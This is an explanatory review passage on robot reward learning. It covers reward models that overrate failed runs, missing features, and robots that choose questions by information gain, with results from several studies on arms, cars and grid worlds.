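Robot reward models appear to share an error of this kind. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three models that score videos of robots against a written task. ReWiND learned from successful runs and artificially altered copies of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress, without further training. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on labels of task progress. Given pairs of real runs that human evaluators had scored, the models ranked the two runs in the same order as the evaluators 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing objects, and 52% to 62% of the time for tool use, where guessing would give 50%.

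In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid. All three models gave the run a high reward, even though they had learned in quite different ways. A planner that used the lowest of their three scores would therefore still have scored the run highly, despite the collision.

Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successes because researchers collect expert demonstrations and filter out the rest. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, also finds few failures in the large public collections, although newer ones have begun to include them. RoboMIND, for example, includes about 5,000 failed runs with notes on their causes.

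Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of failures help by adding them to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of a failed run raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same kinds of task as the test, so the gains show that it helps to know how a particular task goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

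Tian and colleagues also answer the objection that better uncertainty estimates would make bad data unnecessary. They reply that a false positive is a high score for bad behaviour, so researchers have almost no way to calibrate how often this happens if the model has seen only good behaviour. This is a strong argument against trusting the estimates, but uncertainty can still help. The Lavaland robots avoided lava without having seen a bad crossing because their candidate rewards disagreed about it, so bad examples matter most where the candidates agree and are wrong.

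*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested the argument on a real seven-joint Franka arm. It fine-tuned four versions of the reward model Robometer, each on failures from a different source: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people failing at the task, and simulation. It then used each reward model to improve an existing policy on three tasks, with 20 test trials per task. Average success was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73.3% with the four adapted ones.

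The largest error was in stacking cups, where the original model gave about half the full score before any cup had moved, apparently because some were already stacked. Training with that model reduced the policy's success from 45% to 5%. With 60 trials per condition, the improvement over the original model is fairly convincing, but the ranking of the four sources is not.

Training the reward model on ten of the robot's own failed attempts per task improved its scores on a separate benchmark, but training it on 20 lowered them below the scores with no failures. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained for longer when they had more data, so either the extra failures or the longer training could be the cause. Benchmark scores only loosely predicted success on the robot (a correlation of 0.40, p = .139), which makes it hard to choose a reward model without trying it on the arm.

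### New features, requests for features, and unfamiliar scenes

Another way to handle misspecification is to give the robot the feature it lacks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does this with a language model. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system can add a feature for distance from the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. In simulated navigation, an older method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Overall, the new system did better than other ways of editing features. However, it keeps only one edited list, without representing the probability that the list is still incomplete, and it relies on the user to describe the problem.

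An arm can also request help when β is low. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a seven-joint arm requests feature traces when β̂ falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and guides it away several times. The feature should be stronger at each recorded position than at later ones, so a trace with 21 positions provides 210 comparisons for training a small neural network. The arm then adds the network's output to its features and uses the original push again to learn the new feature's weight. The learned rewards carried over to new situations better than rewards learned from full demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach every feature separately before they demonstrate the task.

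The person has to know what they were trying to correct, and the arm has to detect that a feature is missing. In the experiment where avoiding the body also meant avoiding the laptop, β was high, so the arm would not have asked. Merker and colleagues' test for neglected features would not help either, because it examines only features already on the list. Learning the new feature was also difficult when the network received both positions and orientations, because the two were accidentally correlated. Bobu and colleagues reported results for networks that received only one of the two, so the designer had to know which was relevant.

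Some methods detect unfamiliar inputs. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) treats disagreement among policies as a sign that the scene is new. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) instead uses the training loss of a single policy, because disagreement can be misleading when a task has several good solutions. Neither method would necessarily help the arm with the cup, because the table, the laptop and the person could all be familiar while the arm's model lacks only the person's reason for pushing.

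## Robots that ask people to settle what they are unsure of

A cautious garden robot that never learns more about its owner takes the detour on every trip. If the owner does not mind wheels on the moss, the robot loses 6 points each time, or 600 points over a hundred trips, and a single question could have prevented this. Answers are worth more to a cautious robot than to a risk-neutral one. The cautious robot scores 4 points per trip if it always takes the detour and averages 8.2 if it learns the owner's wishes first, so a complete answer is worth 4.2 points per trip, compared with 3.4 for the risk-neutral robot. The robot still has to find questions that people can answer and whose answers change its behaviour.

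### Choosing a question by information gain

Researchers usually choose questions by information gain, the amount by which they expect an answer q to a question Q to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights w. They measure uncertainty by entropy H, here in bits:

I(w; q | Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q, Q)].

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, work with an equivalent form:

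I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can easily give.

Suppose the garden robot shows its owner both routes and asks which they prefer. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to a moss weight of 0, 0.3 to a weight of −1, and 0.1 to a weight of −10. It assumes that the owner picks the crossing with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the crossing's reward minus the detour's.

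| Weight on moss | Probability | Chance that the owner picks the crossing | Owner's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 99.8% | 0.02 bits |
| −1 | 0.3 | 88% | 0.53 bits |
| −10 | 0.1 | almost 0% | 0 bits |

Overall, the robot expects the owner to pick the crossing with probability 0.86, so the entropy of the answer is 0.58 bits. The owner's own uncertainty about the answer averages 0.17 bits. The information gain is the difference, so the question removes on average about 0.40 of the robot's initial 1.30 bits of uncertainty. If the owner picks the detour, the probability that they treasure the moss rises from 10% to 73%. If they pick the crossing, it falls to almost zero.

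Information gain counts everything the robot learns about the weights, whether or not it affects the route. Suppose that instead of asking the owner to choose between routes, the robot could ask whether the owner minds wheels on the moss at all, and always got a correct answer. This question would provide 0.97 bits, so the rule would select it. But an owner who says yes may mind only mildly, and the robot would then take an unnecessary detour. The answer is worth 2.8 points, less than the 3.3 points for the choice between routes.

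Under an older rule, volume removal, the robot asks the question whose answer it expects to rule out the most candidates. A robot that considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that even a choice between two identical trajectories is optimal under this rule. The robot can't predict which one the person will choose, but the person has no basis for choosing, so the information gain is zero.

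In four simulated tasks, including one in which an arm reached among obstacles, robots learned faster when they chose questions by information gain rather than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then gave people 15 questions chosen by each rule. Fifteen people took part in two simulations, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < .005). In the simulations, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from those questions (p < .05). Bıyık's team left that comparison out of the Fetch study because computing the best arm trajectories would have taken too long.

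The method also includes a rule for when to stop asking. Each question has a threshold that reflects the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes, and the robot stops when no question would provide more information than its threshold. The designer has to set these thresholds in bits, which is awkward. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the garden robot would not ask the owner to choose between the routes, although the answer is worth 3.3 points on every trip.

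### Comparing routes that are not the best

Inverse reward design infers the true reward from the behaviour that a designer's proxy produces in training. Suppose a training map has a paved path and two worse routes, one over gravel and one over clover. A good proxy sends the robot along the paving, so the robot learns nothing about whether the designer prefers gravel or clover, which will matter on a map without paving.

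In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot offers the designer a small set of reward functions and asks which would work best on the training map. If one reward leads the robot over gravel and the other over clover, the designer has to compare these two inferior routes. The likelihood is the same as in inverse reward design, except that the sum over alternative proxies covers only the rewards offered. The robot plans once beforehand for each reward in a pool of 100, so it doesn't have to plan while the designer waits. It builds each question greedily, starting with one random reward and repeatedly adding the one that raises the information gain most.

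In a second kind of question, the robot fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the rest, perhaps with sliders. The designer can then judge one or two weights at a time by how they change the robot's route.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-booking problem and on a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, where the robot should approach some objects and avoid others. They measured regret in 100 new environments. Even when they chose the sets of rewards at random, small sets gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after about five answers. Large sets did better at first because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in training. Choosing questions by information gain helped most in the later rounds, when little remained unknown and a random question was unlikely to address it.

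In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features. The robot could learn this reward from questions about simple weighted sums, but only if its candidate rewards included such combinations. Otherwise, its uncertainty fell while its regret stayed high. A robot arm becomes falsely certain in the same way when a person pushes it for a reason the arm cannot represent.

These tests favoured the method because a program answered the questions using the same model of human choice that the robot assumed, and the true reward was on the robot's list of candidates except in the runs that left out combinations of features. The method cannot learn about terrain missing from the training map, such as lava, because asking someone to choose between two rewards that differ only in their weight on that terrain gives zero information gain. The robot also planned with the mean of its posterior,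 so it was no more cautious about things it had not yet asked about.

### Asking in batches and driving carefully meanwhile

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both problems. The robot saves the environments it encounters during use until it has a batch, then asks the same question about each one in turn. Later batches can include terrains absent from the first. Between batches, the robot plans cautiously using its current posterior.

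On 12-by-12 grids, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never reached it. With batches of five environments and five questions per batch, the robot identified the true reward after 30 answers. With ten environments per batch, it needed only 10 answers, all to the same question. The robot learns more about a reward function from answers on ten different maps than from ten questions about one map. But the person has to answer separately for every environment. When Liampas tried a single answer for the whole batch, the robot's belief did not settle on one reward, because a reward can be the best of the set on one map and the worst on another.

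Liampas compared four cautious rules, each applied cell by cell. Two subtract the variance of the reward from its mean, with a coefficient of 1 or 100, and two take the lowest reward among 10 or 100 samples. Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gave the lowest regret and the least variation in reward across the posterior. The coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, so 1 is not necessarily a good default. In the garden, any coefficient above about 0.0058 makes the robot go around the moss.

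Early on, the cautious robot took very conservative routes and earned much less reward than a robot that planned with the mean. Under the stricter rules, example routes stayed close to the start. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", meaning that the robot may give up its goal to stay where rewards are certain. The gap closed once the answers had identified the true reward, at about the point where the mean-planning robot's regret disappeared. The experiment shows that asking questions can remove the disadvantage of caution. It gives less reason to be cautious before the reward is identified, because the cautious robot had higher regret. Its variance was lower, but its rule penalised variance directly.

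In a further test, each of six batches supplied ten answers and introduced new features. The robot reached the best performance after about 40 answers, or four batches, apparently before the last features had appeared, so it can't have learned their weights from behaviour. The candidates probably formed a fixed list of complete weight vectors, as they did for Mindermann and colleagues. With such a list, which a robot in a real garden would not have, identifying the weights on familiar features also identifies the others.

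### Proposing environments where the reward may fail

A robot can search in simulation for environments where its reward might fail, rather than waiting to encounter them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) builds on the way engineers already work, which is to write a reward, revise it when they eventually find a case where it fails, and repeat. The robot treats each version as a proxy for the true reward. It samples possible environments, estimates how much the designer's next proxy would reveal in each, and proposes that the designer work next on the one with the highest information gain. To save computation, the estimate assumes that the designer will reply with the true reward.

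The proposed environments tend to be ones where the current reward fails, even though the robot does not search for failures. An environment is informative only if the plausible rewards lead to different driving in it, because otherwise the designer's next proxy cannot help the robot distinguish between them. When the driving differs, there is a good chance that the current reward leads to the wrong driving.

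He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones, with a reward made of six features. They compared it with using random environments and crowded ones, where cars and cones were close. With simulated designers, their method led to lower regret than either (p < .05). A designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped one of the useful environments, a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward caused a crash.

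Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The rewards designed with their method caused the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, for example because it only just avoided a collision. A direct search for rule violations would have missed these environments.

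Because this method isn't tied to one training map, it can show the designer lava if the simulator can generate it. If a new environment prompts the designer to add a feature, the robot recomputes its posterior from all the earlier proxies with the feature included. But the environments have to resemble those the robot will encounter later, and realistic ones are hard to generate. The method also requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 samples from the posterior and 100 candidate environments, choosing one environment requires solving about 100,000 planning problems.

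### Repairing the belief before asking

An arm that has learned from demonstrations may hold false beliefs about features its teacher neglected, and its first questions then serve to correct them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct these beliefs before the arm asks any questions. The arm sorts features into three groups: irrelevant, relevant and well taught, and relevant but neglected. A language model labels each feature ten times as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the arm uses the majority label. It then separates the well-taught relevant features from the neglected ones by how much they vary across demonstrations.

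The arm summarises its posterior over the weights as a Gaussian with a mean and a precision (the inverse of the variance), and rebuilds it one group at a time.

| Group | Example when carrying coffee | Mean weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Keeping the cup upright | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Distance from the person | 0 | 0, so every weight is equally plausible |
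| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | 0 | High, so the weight stays near 0 |

For an irrelevant feature, the precision is the median precision of the well-taught features multiplied by the share of the ten labels that were "irrelevant". For example, if the well-taught weights have a typical standard deviation of 0.2, their precision is 25. If eight of the ten labels were "irrelevant", the irrelevant feature's precision is 20, which is a standard deviation of about 0.22.

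The arm next shows the user pairs of trajectories and asks which one they prefer, choosing each pair by information gain. Nearly all its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so this criterion already favors trajectories that differ in those features. The arm can also explain that it is uncertain about a feature, such as the distance to the person, and ask the user to focus on it. It then assumes that the answer depends only on that feature.

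Merker and colleagues simulated a seven-joint Jaco arm in two scenes. In one, the arm carried a coffee cup near a laptop and a person. In the other, it carried a sharp utensil below a rack, near a stove and a person. Each scene also had four irrelevant objects. The arm received ten demonstrations in which a simulated teacher ignored one or two of the four relevant features. Across the 20 combinations of scene and ignored features, the corrected belief's advantage over the ordinary posterior averaged 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

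In one version of the arm, replacing the posterior with a Gaussian made learning slightly worse, so the gain comes from the corrections. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less than also correcting the neglected ones. Another version aimed questions at the neglected features but kept the old belief, and it also did worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding misleading evidence, which leads to better questions.

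The arm did worse at first when it misclassified features, such as when it treated height above the table as neglected in some coffee-carrying cases. It classifies the features only once, so later answers cannot correct the classification itself.

### When explanations stop helping

With one neglected feature, explanations raised the simulated arm's reward during the first few questions, but the reward later declined. It declined because the squares of the weights cannot sum to more than 1. Suppose the person cares equally about keeping the cup upright and keeping it away from the laptop, with weights of 0.7 each. Answers that consider only the laptop show that distance is good, but not how much tilt the person would accept for it. If these answers raise the laptop's weight to 0.9, the weight on keeping the cup upright can be at most √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44. The arm then tilts the cup too readily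 to gain distance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding neglected features to the set people consider as those features are identified, but have not tested this.

Explanations helped more in a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks in each of four conditions. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < .001 for both). They helped about equally when used alone and most when combined. People also found explained questions easier to answer (p = .002) and reported less workload. However, participants did not significantly prefer explanations overall, and one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

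The results with real and simulated users differ in one respect. When the arm's belief was uncorrected, explanations lowered the reward that simulated users could eventually teach it, but after ten questions real users did better with explanations than without. Without explanations, the simulated user weighed all the features consistently, but real people probably did not.

To isolate the effect of the questions, the experimenters told participants what the arm should do, supplied the flawed demonstrations from a simulated teacher and gave the arm the correct sorting of features. The effect of sorting errors on real users is therefore unknown.

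Merker and colleagues also ran learned trajectories on a real Franka arm carrying a knife in a kitchen, using rewards learned offline in a simulation of the room. When the demonstrations had neglected a cat on the counter, the arm with the ordinary posterior still carried the knife closer to the cat after ten questions than the arm with the corrected belief did. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the two arms behaved alike. The available trajectories varied widely in blade direction, so even random pairs provided useful comparisons.

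### Asking for another demonstration instead

In the same group's earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the teacher does more of the work. When the arm finds a neglected feature, it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations focused on it. The arm then treats the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature, and the original ones as evidence mainly about the well-taught features.

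Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a real Franka arm by hand. Each person gave three new demonstrations per task in each of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. On a scale where the full range of rewards is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with the explanation, but worsened by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the plan, so more demonstrations are not necessarily better. Many people who watched the arm misjudged which feature was the problem.

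The improvement depended on how the arm weighted the features in the demonstrations. When the experimenters weighted all features equally, the explained demonstrations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. An explanation seems to help largely because it helps the arm identify which part of a demonstration to learn from.

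The robot's explanation of its uncertainty also has to be clear. After hearing that the arm was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. These demonstrations moved the learned weight in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

They later compared the effort reported in the two studies, using the explanation conditions and a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions by clicking on a preferred video and 31.7 for guiding the arm (p = .002). That difference is expected. It is more useful to know that there was no sign the questions were mentally harder. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for guiding, which was not a significant difference, and the scores were close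 when physical demand was left out. However, a comparison of two separate groups of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Time, attention and safety

Even easy questions take time, and people may lose patience if the robot does not seem to improve. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that choosing questions by information gain causes this problem, because it favours options that the robot's current estimate rates equally. When that estimate is nearly correct, the person also finds the options about equally good, and with the usual linear rewards they are often all mediocre. The robot therefore learns more about what the person wants without showing them better behaviour.

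Their alternative draws options from a region that shifts towards what the person has ranked highly, then picks options that differ clearly from one another. In simulation, its suggestions were better throughout. Pure information gain recovered the weights more accurately with four or eight features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. With 32 features, it took about 6 seconds to choose each question, compared with 5 milliseconds for the alternative. Information gain remains a reasonable choice for a coffee-carrying arm with eight features, though the person may need some other sign of progress. Non-expert users preferred the alternative when teaching a real arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make gestures.

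People's attention is harder to manage than their time. Suppose one video shows a level cup passing 10 centimetres from a laptop, and another shows a slightly tilted cup passing at 40 centimetres. A person who watches only the cup picks the first. If the arm assumes they considered every feature, it infers that distance from the laptop matters little. Asking people to focus on the laptop reduces this error, but if they keep weighing all the features, as one participant said they liked to do, the arm wrongly attributes the whole choice to the laptop. In both cases, the arm does not check which features the person considered.

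In the question study, people watched simulated arms because, as Merker and colleagues explain, running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would make the real arm safe, but it would also remove the bad behaviour that people need to reject, and a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour tends to score bad behaviour too highly. A video may not convey how close a hot cup feels, though, so people might answer questions about the arm's distance from a person differently if they watched a real arm.

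The arm also needs a way to plan before it has enough answers, because planning with the corrected mean would ignore the laptop. With a suitable reference point, it could use a cautious rule until then. Suppose the weight on distance from the laptop is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5 per metre, and the teacher usually stayed 40 centimetres away. If the arm compares its reward with the teacher's under each weight, its worst case at a distance of d metres is −0.5 × |d − 0.4|, which is highest at 40 centimetres. The arm would therefore keep the teacher's usual distance until the answers favoured one of the weights. Merker and colleagues did not test caution and questions together, so the only evidence for combining them comes from Liampas's grids.
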